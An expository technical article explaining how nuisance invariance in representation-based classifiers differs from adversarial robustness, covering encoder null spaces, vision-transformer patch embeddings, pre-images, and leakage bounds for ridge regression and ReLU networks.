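# Nuisance invariance in representation-based classifiers and how it differs from adversarial robustness

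## Classifiers, representations and changes to the input

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, to one of a fixed set of categories. Many classifiers first turn the input into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation, and then compute the category from that list alone. Information left out of the representation therefore cannot affect the category. For example, if the representation includes an animal's shape but nothing about the background, a cow on grass and the same cow on sand are assigned to the same category.

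A classifier has nuisance invariance when its output stays the same under input changes that do not matter for the task. This property is easy to confuse with adversarial robustness, which is defined by the size of the change rather than its kind. A classifier is adversarially robust when no change up to a particular small size makes its output wrong, even if an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier picks the change.

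### Encoder and readout

Let $x$ be the input, written as a vector of $d$ numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel). The encoder $g$ maps $x$ to a representation $z = g(x)$, a vector of $k$ numbers. The readout $f$ maps $z$ to the output. The whole classifier is then

$$h(x) = f(g(x)).$$

Ordinary neural networks also fit this description. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) split a standard model into an encoder, typically a large neural network, and a much lighter readout, which they call the "task head".

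*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), for example, describes an encoder that maps the pixels of an X-ray to scores for a few findings, such as bone spurs, and a readout that computes the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. Severity is a number, but the same design also works for categories. A representation like this, with a few coordinates from which the readout computes its output, is a concept representation.

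In a text example, a language model processes a film review and computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) uses the final token's vector to represent the whole text, because it incorporates information from all the tokens before it. The model's own readout predicts the next token, but a different readout, perhaps just a weighted sum of the coordinates, could use the same vector to classify the review as "positive" or "negative". The coordinates here have no names, and experiments are needed to test whether a few directions in the vector space correspond to concepts.

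### The oracle, and changes that keep or change the label

Deciding whether a change is irrelevant requires the correct label for both the original and the changed input. These labels usually come from an oracle, a function $o$ that returns the correct label for any input. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2018) allows the oracle to be a human judge or the unknown true function that the classifier is supposed to learn. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) adds a "garbage class" for inputs with no sensible label, such as an image that is not a digit in a digit-reading task. In its experiments, a group of people served as the oracle, and a changed image counted as having a new label only if about 70% of the group agreed on that label.

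With an oracle in hand, Jacobsen and colleagues define two kinds of change. A perturbation $\delta$ of an input $x$ is a nuisance perturbation if $o(x+\delta) = o(x)$, and a semantic perturbation if $o(x+\delta) \neq o(x)$. Their examples of the former are shifting the object within the image and covering part of it. For the film review, a paraphrase is a nuisance perturbation, while swapping "gripping" for "tedious" is probably a semantic one. (With text, $x+\delta$ is shorthand for an edit, since nobody adds vectors to sentences.)

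Jacobsen and colleagues also discuss an artificial task in which the oracle is a formula. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and the label is which sphere the point lies on. Rotating a point about the centre never changes its label, but stretching it from radius 1 to radius 10 does. For most real tasks, the only way to find out whether a change is semantic is to ask people.

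Under this definition, whether a perturbation is a nuisance depends on the task and the input, not on any classifier. For example, the same few added pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 but leave the identity of a 7 unchanged.

### Three meanings of "nuisance"

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance differently, as a random variable $n$ that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label $y$. This means $I(y;n) = 0$, where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one learns about one variable from seeing the other. They call a representation $z$ invariant to $n$ if $I(z;n) = 0$. The definition applies to a whole population of inputs, so it can't be applied to a single photograph. It is also very general. Achille and Soatto prove that, for any joint distribution of inputs and discrete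 labels, one can write the input as a deterministic function of the label and some nuisance.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt, gives "nuisance" a geometric meaning. In its mathematical model, the correct output is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, $y = \langle w, x\rangle$, and the weights always have the form $w = U\beta$. Here $U$ is a $d \times r$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, with $r$ much smaller than $d$, and $\beta$ varies from task to task. The output therefore depends on $x$ only through the $r$ concept coordinates $z = U^\top x$. The columns of $U$ span the concept subspace, and a nuisance direction is any direction $v$ perpendicular to that subspace, so $U^\top v = 0$.

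Whether the background of an animal photograph counts as a nuisance depends on which of these meanings is used. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls it a nuisance, and it is one by the oracle's standard, because people still call a cow a cow when it is standing in snow. But cows mostly stand on grass and penguins mostly near snow, so the background is not independent of the label and is therefore not a nuisance under Achille and Soatto's definition.

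Models can classify images better than chance from the background alone, so backgrounds must carry information about the label. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and trained models on only the backgrounds. The models identified the class about 40–50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, gave existing models a harder test, using ImageNet's thousand fine-grained categories. They cut the object out of each picture, filled the hole with plausible scenery, and asked for the missing object's category. Six representative models were right 13.3% of the time on average, against about 0.1% for guessing.

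This dependence is the problem Puli and colleagues set out to solve. They consider a family of data distributions that differ only in how the nuisance relates to the label, so that cows might stand mostly on grass in one collection and mostly on snow in another. In the family's "nuisance-randomized" distribution, either animal is equally likely to appear on either background, so the background is independent of the label. They therefore treat a nuisance as something whose relation to the label is liable to change, and independence has to be created by reweighting the data or generating new images. Similarly, in their text example, directors' names in film reviews go with positive verdicts during periods when those directors make well-liked films, and stop doing so later.

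Whether the background is a nuisance in the geometric sense depends on the concept subspace. If one concept coordinate measures greenness, a change from grass to sand is not a nuisance direction, because it changes that coordinate. The same change may well be a nuisance direction if the coordinates measure only horns and hooves.

In the model of Tang and colleagues, the relations between the meanings can be worked out exactly. The input is split into its concept coordinates $z$ and its remaining coordinates $t$. Changing $t$ alone leaves $y = \langle \beta, z\rangle$ unchanged, so every geometric nuisance preserves the label. Whether $t$ is independent of the label depends on the covariance between $t$ and $z$. If that covariance is zero, $t$ and $z$ are independent because the inputs are Gaussian, and $t$ is a nuisance in all three senses. If it is not zero, $t$ can predict the label without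 influencing it, like the grass behind the cow. A change that preserves the label is not always a geometric nuisance, however. When there are two or more concept coordinates, moving $z$ at right angles to $\beta$ keeps the label for that task the same, even though the change lies inside the concept subspace.

All this assumes that the concept coordinates determine the label, which is usually false when people list the concepts by hand. Almudévar and colleagues use "nuisances" for any information in the input that the listed concepts do not account for, and they distinguish concepts from nuisances only by whether somebody has annotated them. They also point out that the label typically depends on more than the listed concepts, so a nuisance in their sense can matter a good deal for the right answer.

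### Directions that a model ignores

A fourth term is needed to describe what a particular classifier does, since the definitions above do not. An ignored direction is a direction of input change $v$ that leaves the representation unchanged, $g(x+v) = g(x)$, whether or not the representation should change. A compact representation must ignore some changes. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and any continuous encoder that reduces them to ten concept scores must give many different images the same scores.

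A representation can retain information about a nuisance, such as the background of an image. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) examined CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that map images and captions to vectors in a shared space. They made 300,000 images by pasting objects onto unrelated backgrounds, then compared the vector for each combined image with the sum of the vectors for its two parts. The average similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2 in one standard network size, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for the networks of that size that learned from images without captions. On this evidence, CLIP and SigLIP 2 represent such an image roughly as an object vector plus a background vector.

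The score warrants some caution because, as Zaazou and Thomas themselves note, natural images occupy only a narrow cone of the space, where vectors point in similar directions whatever the images depict. The classification results are more direct evidence. In the Waterbirds test, models classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and both kinds appear on both water and land backgrounds. CLIP was right 74.5% of the time overall but only 51.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%. Bersch and colleagues found the same dependence on background across 35 models, with accuracy falling by about 9 to 19 percentage points when they moved objects from the most fitting backgrounds to the least fitting ones.

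Conversely, a classifier can ignore a direction even though moving along it changes the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues call the resulting inputs invariance-based adversarial examples.

### Budgets, norms and worst-case error

An attacker who could change the input without limit could replace the cow with a penguin, so any claim of adversarial robustness must include a perturbation budget, the set of changes the attacker may make. The most common budget requires some norm of $\delta$ to be at most $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. Shifting every one of those 150,528 numbers by 0.01 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.01 but an $\ell_2$ norm of nearly 4.

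Neither norm measures changes in meaning very well. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of $\ell_2$ norm 19. They then added random noise of the same norm to the original, and the picture still showed a goldfinch. An $\ell_2$ budget of 19 therefore allows both a semantic change and a nuisance change.

The standard measure of failure under a budget is the robust error,

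$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{h(x+\delta) \neq y\}\right].$$

For each example, the term inside the brackets is 1 if at least one allowed change makes the classifier wrong, and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages this term over examples. The formula keeps the original label $y$ for the changed input, which is valid only if every change within the budget preserves the label. This assumption is reasonable for small budgets but false for a budget of 19, as the pineapple shows.

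Classifiers fail far more often on the worst background for each object than on a random one. Xiao and colleagues swapped backgrounds while leaving the object in place. When the new background came from a random class instead of the right one, accuracy dropped by 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and its training data. When they searched for the most damaging background for each object, then for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the classifier output the background's class.

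Nobody can check every perturbation in a ball for a neural network, so researchers search for one that causes a misclassification. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which is central to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The search starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss (a smooth stand-in for error), moves the result back within the budget if necessary, and repeats these steps. Researchers often run it from many starting points. Finding a misclassification proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that input, but one may still exist if the search fails.

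A classifier $h$ is invariant to a stated set of nuisance changes at an input $x$ if $h(x+\delta) = h(x)$ for every $\delta$ in the set. It is adversarially robust at $x$ within a budget $\varepsilon$ if no change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ makes the output wrong, that is, gives $h(x+\delta) \neq o(x+\delta)$. Robustness compares the output with the true label, whereas invariance compares it only with the output on $x$, so a classifier that answers "cow" to every input is invariant.

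If the stated set contained every label-preserving change, nuisance invariance and adversarial robustness would no longer differ. A classifier invariant to that set would give one answer for all cows and one for all penguins, so if it were right about one member of each class, it would be right about all of them. An encoder that only removes the background doesn't come close to this, because its output is guaranteed to stay the same only when the grass changes, and the attacker's budget also allows changes to the cow's pixels.

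## What a concept representation ignores exactly

### Linear encoders

The simplest encoder multiplies the input by a fixed matrix, $g(x) = U^\top x$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The output is then $h(x) = f(U^\top x)$, and the readout $f$ can be any function at all. If $v$ is perpendicular to every column of $U$, then $U^\top v = 0$ and

$$h(x+v) = f(U^\top x + U^\top v) = f(U^\top x) = h(x).$$

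The identity holds at every input and for a $v$ of any length.

For example, let $U = (1,1,0)^\top/\sqrt{2}$ and $x = (2,0,5)$. The only concept coordinate is $(2+0)/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. The vector $v = (1,-1,100)$ is perpendicular to $U$, and adding it gives $x+v = (3,-1,105)$, which has the same coordinate, $(3-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Although $v$ is more than 18 times as long as $x$, adding it cannot change any readout of that coordinate. Adding $(0.1, 0.1, 0)$ to $x$ instead raises the coordinate to about 1.556, even though this change is only about 1/700 as long as $v$.

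Most perturbations are neither perpendicular to the concept subspace nor inside it. The matrix $P = UU^\top$ projects any perturbation $\delta$ onto the subspace, and since $U^\top P = U^\top$,

$$h(x+\delta) = h(x+P\delta).$$

In the example, $\delta = (1,0,0)$ has the same effect as $P\delta = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the same decomposition for any linear layer of a neural network. Perturbations with the same projection have the same effect, whatever their lengths, and the shortest of them is the projection itself.

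The invariance doesn't depend on having perpendicular unit columns, which just make the projection easy to write down. For any matrix $A$, the encoder $g(x) = Ax$ ignores every vector $v$ with $Av = 0$. These vectors form the null space of $A$, which has dimension $d - \text{rank}(A)$. In the example, the dimension is $3-1 = 2$, and the null space consists of all linear combinations of $(1,-1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$.

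In the model of Tang and colleagues, a predictor is exactly invariant to nuisance directions if it receives only the concept coordinates, while one fitted to the whole input has some leakage from those directions.

### Networks with a linear first step

The same algebra applies to many nonlinear networks. A typical first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W_1$, adds a constant vector and applies a nonlinear function to each number. If $W_1 v = 0$, the later layers receive the same numbers for $x+v$ as for $x$, so adding $v$ can't change the output. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, trained a small network of this kind on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Its first layer turns 784 pixel values into 32 numbers, so the network ignores a subspace of $784 - 32 = 752$ dimensions. It still classified 99.79%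 of its training images correctly.

Convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters over the image, often ignore no direction in this way. One 3 by 3 filter applied without padding turns a 28 by 28 image into 26 by 26 numbers, so its null space usually has 108 dimensions. But a layer with six filters ignores only the directions that all six ignore, and Li and Short think the six null spaces are unlikely to share any vector except zero.

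Chen and colleagues varied the output size of the first convolutional layer in several networks. The ignored subspace shrank as the output grew, and it vanished once the layer produced more numbers than it received. They also added noise from the ignored subspace to small colour photographs and ran them through ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The root-mean-square change in the output was below $10^{-14}$, which is the size of rounding error, even when they made the noise 32 times larger. Random noise changed the output by 0.12 at the smallest magnitude and 5.0 at the largest.

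A layer with no null space may still have directions that barely affect its output. Chen and colleagues found the direction that changes the layer's output least, and noise along it moved the final output by 0.0003 to 0.0105 over the same range of magnitudes. This change grows in proportion to the noise, unlike the change from null-space noise.

Although a vector can have any length, the noise added to a photograph is limited because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Chen and colleagues therefore penalised values outside the permitted range when they searched for noise that would change an image as much as possible. Within that limit, they could still alter the images heavily without any loss of accuracy, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel reduced the same network's accuracy by 32 percentage points.

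### Pre-images and Jacobian null spaces

With a nonlinear encoder, the changes that leave the representation alone usually depend on the input. The pre-image of a representation is the set of all inputs that the encoder maps to it,

$$\{x^* : g(x^*) = g(x)\}.$$

An encoder ignores a change $v$ at $x$ exactly when $x+v$ lies in the pre-image of $x$'s representation, the set of inputs that share that representation. For a linear encoder, this set is flat and consists of all points $x+n$ with $n$ in the encoder's null space. For a nonlinear encoder, it is usually curved.

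The usual tool for studying a curved set is the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of partial derivatives of the encoder's $k$ outputs with respect to its $d$ inputs. For a small change $\delta$,

$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + J(x)\delta.$$

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses this approximation to argue that the training objective affects which directions an encoder stays sensitive to. When $J(x)v = 0$, the encoder ignores $v$ only to first order. Bradshaw (2026), in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, shows that for a smooth function a step of size $t$ along such a $v$ changes the output by an amount of order $t^2$, so halving the step cuts the change to about a quarter.

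A classifier that reads only the length of its input shows the difference. Jacobsen and colleagues use one to classify points as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or 10. The encoder is $g(x) = \|x\|$, and the readout outputs "outer sphere" if the length exceeds the midpoint, 5.5. The pre-image of 1 under $g$ is the whole unit sphere, so rotating a point on that sphere by any angle about the centre doesn't change its encoding.

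At a point $x$ on the unit sphere, the Jacobian is the row vector $x^\top$, and its null space contains all the directions perpendicular to $x$, which are tangent to the sphere. A tangent step of length $t$ leads to a point of length $\sqrt{1+t^2}$. For $t = 0.1$ the length is about 1.005, so the representation changes by about 0.005. For $t = 6$ the length is about 6.08, and the predicted class changes. The output of the linear encoder above did not change after a step of length 100.

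Staying on the pre-image requires correcting each step. In this example, moving the point 0.005 straight towards the centre restores the length. Bradshaw corrects steps for general smooth models with Newton's method, which repeatedly computes the smallest correction that would cancel the remaining change if the model were linear. Four or five corrections typically reduce the change to rounding error.

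*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) applies a looser correction to ordinary image classifiers. Its algorithm moves one photograph towards another, removes the component of each step along the loss gradient, and then adds a small change that raises the classifier's confidence in the original class. It stops if the confidence falls by more than a set tolerance, so the invariance it finds is approximate. Starting from a goose, with a Scottish terrier as the target, it reached a picture that people would call a dog, while ResNet-50 classified the image as a goose with very high confidence throughout.

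A smooth encoder with $k$ outputs imposes $k$ equations on $d$ input values, so wherever its Jacobian has rank $k$, the pre-image is locally a surface of $d-k$ dimensions. For an encoder that computes ten concept scores from a 224 by 224 colour photograph, this surface has 150,518 dimensions. Bradshaw points out that this count does not depend on the architecture.

This abundance of ignored changes at each input does not give even one direction that the encoder ignores at every input. Bradshaw therefore distinguishes the transformations that a model cannot detect at one particular input from those it cannot detect at any. For the length-reading classifier, the vector from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ is an ignored change at the first point, but adding the same vector at $(0,1)$ gives $(-1,2)$, which has length 2.24. No nonzero vector leaves the length unchanged at every starting point, although every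 rotation does. (Designers can build invariance to rotations into a network deliberately.)

### From the representation to the predicted class

Later stages of a classifier can only add to what the earlier ones ignore. If two inputs have the same representation at some layer, they also have the same logits, the scores that the network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. And if they have the same logits, they have the same predicted class. Hence

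$$\text{layer pre-image} \subseteq \text{logit pre-image} \subseteq \text{pre-image of the predicted class}.$$

Jacobsen and colleagues define these three sets, but their printed formula reverses the second inclusion. In the spheres task, the layer pre-image of a point on the unit sphere is that sphere, while the pre-image of its predicted class is the ball of radius 5.5.

Chen and colleagues worked out which extra changes several common layers ignore. The ReLU function, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit at $-3$ can move to $-50$ or $0$ without affecting later layers. Any change to a unit at $+3$ does affect them, so the extra ignored changes depend on the input. Functions that never give two inputs the same output, such as the sigmoid, add none.

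This also corrects Bradshaw's claim that the directions a ReLU network ignores at each input are exactly the null space of its first weight matrix. The network always ignores those directions, but at a particular input it usually ignores many others too. Li and Short make the safer claim that, in most cases, the directions in the null space are the only ones the network ignores at every input.

### Null-space noise in vision transformers

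A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and uses a linear map to turn the pixel values of each patch into a vector, the patch embedding. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* that when a patch has more pixel values than its embedding has dimensions, certain noise patterns can be added to the pixels at any strength without changing the network's output.

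A ViT-small with patches of 32 by 32 pixels maps the $3 \times 32 \times 32 = 3072$ values in each patch to 384 embedding dimensions, which leaves a null space of $3072 - 384 = 2688$ dimensions. Noise in this null space does not change the embedding, and it can differ from patch to patch. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 patches, so the network ignores 131,712 of the image's 150,528 dimensions, or seven eighths.

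Smaller patches and longer embeddings shrink or eliminate the null space. ViT-base with 16 by 16 patches has 768 values per patch and 768 embedding dimensions, and Liu and colleagues measured a null space of only 2 dimensions. With 8 by 8 patches, the model has no null space. A large null space can hold recognisable pictures. Liu and colleagues used null-space noise to lay a visible conference logo over photographs without changing any of the predicted classes.

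The layers after the patch embedding, which Liu and colleagues call the encoder, are nonlinear. Liu and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the weight matrices, the attention heads in one layer can ignore a nonzero vector exactly. The proof covers only the output of the heads. A transformer layer also adds its input to that output, so the vector would still reach the next layer.

In practice they settle for an approximation. They look for a single vector $\tilde v$ that, added to the patch embeddings $u$ of any image, changes the output probabilities $p$ very little on average,

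$$\mathbb{E}_u\,\|p(u+\tilde v) - p(u)\| \le \epsilon.$$

Gradient descent finds such vectors, and some of them are long. Liu and colleagues shuffled the entries of a vector, which keeps its length but changes its direction. The predictions became much worse, so the direction must matter. But the condition is an average over images, so it allows a large change on a few of them.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on this noise, hoping to enlarge the set of vectors that the models tolerate. In each of 20 rounds, they started from large random noise, adjusted it until its average effect fell below a threshold of 0.03, and then trained the model for 40 steps on both clean and noisy embeddings. Over the rounds, the noise vectors that met the threshold grew longer, which suggests that the set of approximately ignored vectors expanded.

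ViT-small's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs rose from 74.19% to 77.47%. Its average over eleven tests (clean images, four attacks and six collections of altered or unusual images) rose from 26.54 to 34.45. ViT-base's average rose from 34.01 to 39.39. For a ViT-base model that had already gone through a form of adversarial training, meaning training on perturbations chosen to cause errors, the average rose only from 43.41 to 43.61.

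The ViT-small comparisons help separate the effect of null-space noise from that of fine-tuning in general. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attack is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient and here changes each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range.

| Fine-tuning of ViT-small | One-step attack | New photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
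| None | 13.79 | 62.51 | 14.26 |
| Random noise | 23.18 | 62.20 | 14.77 |
| Null-space noise | 25.95 | 66.50 | 25.67 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues' method) | 39.37 | 58.88 | 21.36 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES, which also trains on clean images) | 38.85 | 63.37 | 26.43 |

Random noise alone produced about three quarters of the improvement against the attack. The null-space noise made a clearer difference on new photographs and sketches, where random noise did almost nothing. Both kinds of adversarial training did far better against the attack, which is a weak, single-step one. Under a stronger attack that optimises the perturbation over many steps, the model fine-tuned on null-space noise was right only 9.37% of the time, up from 4.63%.

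### Whether the ignored directions are the right ones

None of the proofs above involves the oracle, so they don't show whether the correct label stays the same when the output does. Li and Short used this gap to hide one digit inside another. They took the part of a "cover" digit that lies in the network's 752-dimensional null space and added a faint copy of the part of a second digit that lies outside it. People see the cover digit, but the network classifies the image as the hidden digit with high confidence.

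A classifier can have this problem and still be highly accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues consider a second classifier for the two spheres, which computes the length from the first 99 coordinates and ignores the last. On a typical point the last coordinate is only about a tenth of the radius, so the computed length is about 0.995 for the inner sphere and 9.95 for the outer one. Both lengths are far from the threshold of 5.5, and the classifier reached perfect accuracy in their test.

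The classifier is also exactly invariant to the last coordinate. Raising that coordinate of a typical inner point from 0.1 to 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere, but the classifier still computes a norm of 0.995 from the other coordinates and labels the point "inner". Jacobsen and colleagues note that moving every inner point to the outer sphere this way reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance.

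## Why trained models ignore nuisance directions only approximately

The classifiers in the last section ignore some directions exactly because a designer chose the coordinates or because a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. A model fitted to data learns from a limited number of examples which directions matter, and it usually keeps some dependence, called leakage, on the ones that don't.

### Ridge regression on the whole input

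For linear regression, Tang and colleagues derive an exact formula for the leakage. Their model has $M$ demonstrations, which stand for the worked examples in a language model's prompt. Each demonstration is a Gaussian input $x_i$ with an output $y_i = \langle w, x_i\rangle$, and the true weights $w = U\beta$ use only the $r$ concept coordinates. The predictor does not know $U$. It runs ridge regression on all $d$ coordinates, choosing the weights $\hat w$ that minimise

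$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(y_i - \langle \hat w, x_i\rangle\right)^2 + \lambda\|\hat w\|^2.$$

The first term is the error on the demonstrations, and the second is a penalty on large weights.

Leakage can arise from a single demonstration. Suppose the input has one concept coordinate $z$ and one nuisance coordinate $t$, the true rule is $y = z$, and the only demonstration is $z = 1$, $t = 0.5$, $y = 1$. The weights $(1, 0)$ fit it, but so do $(0, 2)$ and infinitely many others. With a tiny penalty, ridge regression picks the shortest weights that fit, which are $(0.8, 0.4)$. Its output changes by 0.4 whenever $t$ changes by 1, although the true output does not change.

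The general formula uses the sample covariance $S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, split into blocks. $S_{11}$ measures how the concept coordinates vary among the demonstrations, $S_{22}$ does the same for the nuisance coordinates, and $S_{21} = S_{12}^\top$ measures how the two vary together.

First, consider a ridge regression on the concept coordinates alone. Its estimate is

$$\hat\beta = (S_{11}+\lambda I)^{-1}S_{11}\beta,$$

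which falls short of the true $\beta$ because the penalty shrinks it. The shortfall is $\beta - \hat\beta = \lambda(S_{11}+\lambda I)^{-1}\beta$.

Second, the full regression uses the nuisance coordinates to make up part of that shortfall, to the extent that they happen to vary with the concept coordinates in the sample. The weights it gives them are

$$\gamma = H^{-1}S_{21}(\beta-\hat\beta), \qquad H = S_{22}+\lambda I - S_{21}(S_{11}+\lambda I)^{-1}S_{12}.$$

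Roughly speaking, $H$ measures how much the nuisance coordinates vary in ways that the concept coordinates cannot predict, plus the penalty.

Third, the prediction for a new input with concept coordinates $z$ and nuisance coordinates $t$ is

$$\hat f(x) = \underbrace{z^\top\hat\beta}_{\text{concept regression}} + \underbrace{\left(t^\top - z^\top(S_{11}+\lambda I)^{-1}S_{12}\right)\gamma}_{\text{leakage}}.$$

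Adding a nuisance direction $v$ to the input changes only $t$, so the output changes by the inner product of $\gamma$ with the nuisance coordinates of $v$.

Leakage is zero if $S_{21} = 0$, but a finite sample almost always contains some chance correlation between concept and nuisance coordinates, even when they are independent in the population. In the one-demonstration example, $S_{21}$ is 0.5, the shortfall is about $\lambda$, and $H$ is about $1.25\lambda$. The factors of $\lambda$ cancel, so $\gamma = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4$ however small the penalty is.

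This cancellation depends on having fewer demonstrations than coordinates. With more demonstrations than coordinates and no errors in the outputs, only the true weights fit the data, and the leakage vanishes as the penalty goes to zero. A dozen examples in a prompt are far too few to determine the weights when the input has thousands of coordinates.

### How much leakage the bound allows

Tang and colleagues also bound the effect of any nuisance direction. They set the penalty to $\lambda_0/M$ for a fixed $\lambda_0$ and assume that concept and nuisance coordinates are independent in the population. If $M$ is large enough compared with $r$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $v$ perpendicular to the concept subspace satisfies

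$$|\hat f(x+v)-\hat f(x)| \le K\,R\,\|v\|\sqrt{\frac{r+\log(a/\delta)}{M}}.$$

Here $a$ is a numerical constant, and $K$ depends only on $\lambda_0$ and the covariance of the concept coordinates. $R$ is the square root of the total nuisance variance plus a smaller term that depends on the largest variance in any single nuisance direction.

This bound halves if the number of demonstrations quadruples, and doubles if every nuisance variance quadruples. It depends on the number of input coordinates only through $R$. With 4,000 nuisance coordinates of variance 1, for example, $R$ is at least 63.

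The bound covers the worst case, a nuisance perturbation that points along $\gamma$. A random nuisance perturbation of the same length usually has a much smaller effect because it is nearly perpendicular to $\gamma$. With 4,000 nuisance coordinates, the typical effect is about 1/63 of the worst case. Testing a model with random noise in the nuisance directions can therefore miss most of its leakage.

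The bound can also be far above the actual leakage. Tang and colleagues derive it by allowing $H$ to be as small as the penalty, which is realistic when demonstrations are scarce, but $H$ is much larger when they are plentiful. Suppose $z$ and $t$ both have variance 1 in the sample, their chance correlation is 0.2, and the penalty is 0.1. The weight on $t$ is then 0.017. With four times as many demonstrations, the chance correlation typically halves to 0.1 and the penalty falls to 0.025, so the weight drops to 0.0024, about a seventh as large.

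Errors in the outputs remove this advantage because the nuisance coordinates correlate with them by chance. This second source of leakage produces weights that only halve when $M$ quadruples. Tang and colleagues warn that the number of concept coordinates alone does not control this extra term. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the penalty is negligible, a nuisance direction with standard deviation $s$ gets a weight of about $\sigma/(s\sqrt{M})$. Directions that vary little in the data can therefore get the largest spurious weights, as long as they vary enough to outweigh the penalty.

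Correlation in the population is harder to deal with, because collecting more photographs of cows on grass doesn't separate the cows from the grass. The bound gains a term that is proportional to the strength of the correlation and does not shrink as $M$ grows, although the leakage itself may still shrink. If the correlation between $z$ and $t$ is 0.6 and the penalty stays at 0.1, the weight on $t$ settles at 0.071 however many demonstrations there are. But if the penalty shrinks as $1/M$ and the outputs contain no errors, the weight goes to zero, because enough data can separate two imperfectly correlated coordinates.

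A predictor restricted to the concept coordinates has no leakage, however few demonstrations it gets. Tang and colleagues give a Bayesian example. The predictor starts with a Gaussian prior over $\beta$, updates it on the concept coordinates of the demonstrations, and predicts $\mu^\top U^\top x$, where $\mu$ is the posterior mean. After a single demonstration, $\mu$ may be a poor estimate of $\beta$, but nuisance directions still have exactly zero effect. With noisy outputs, $\mu$ equals the concept-only ridge estimate with penalty $\lambda = \sigma^2/M$, so ordinary ridge regression would also be exactly invariant if it were given $U$.

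All of these results are about a regression that stands in for a language model. Earlier work found that transformers can approximate least-squares predictors in controlled settings, but Tang and colleagues do not claim that their theorem describes what happens inside a transformer. They test that separately by replacing parts of a model's internal activations.

### Directions in which the training data never vary

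Ridge regression gives zero weight to a direction in which the demonstrations do not vary, because only the penalty acts on that weight. A neural network starts with random weights on such a direction, and training without a penalty does not remove them.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out the consequences for a network with one hidden layer,

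$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0, \langle w_i, x\rangle).$$

The sign of $N(x)$ is the predicted class. Training adjusts the vectors $w_i$ but keeps each $u_i$ fixed at $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The $w_i$ start as Gaussian noise with variance $1/d$ per coordinate. All training inputs lie in a linear subspace $P$ of dimension $d-\ell$.

Unlike the concept subspace, this data subspace contains every direction in which the training inputs vary, including nuisance directions such as a changing background. No two training inputs differ in any of the $\ell$ directions perpendicular to it.

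For each training input $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a multiple of $x$. Gradient descent therefore only adds multiples of training inputs to $w_i$, which all lie in $P$, so the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ keeps its random initial value throughout training. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) notes the same for regression with ReLU networks.

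These leftover weights don't affect accuracy on ordinary inputs, because they only ever multiply zeros. They matter once somebody adds a perturbation perpendicular to $P$. Melamed and colleagues prove that at any point of $P$, the gradient of the output in the perpendicular directions has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

with high probability, where $k$ is the number of hidden units active at that point. If half the units are active and half the dimensions are perpendicular to the data, this is about 0.35, whatever the size of the network.

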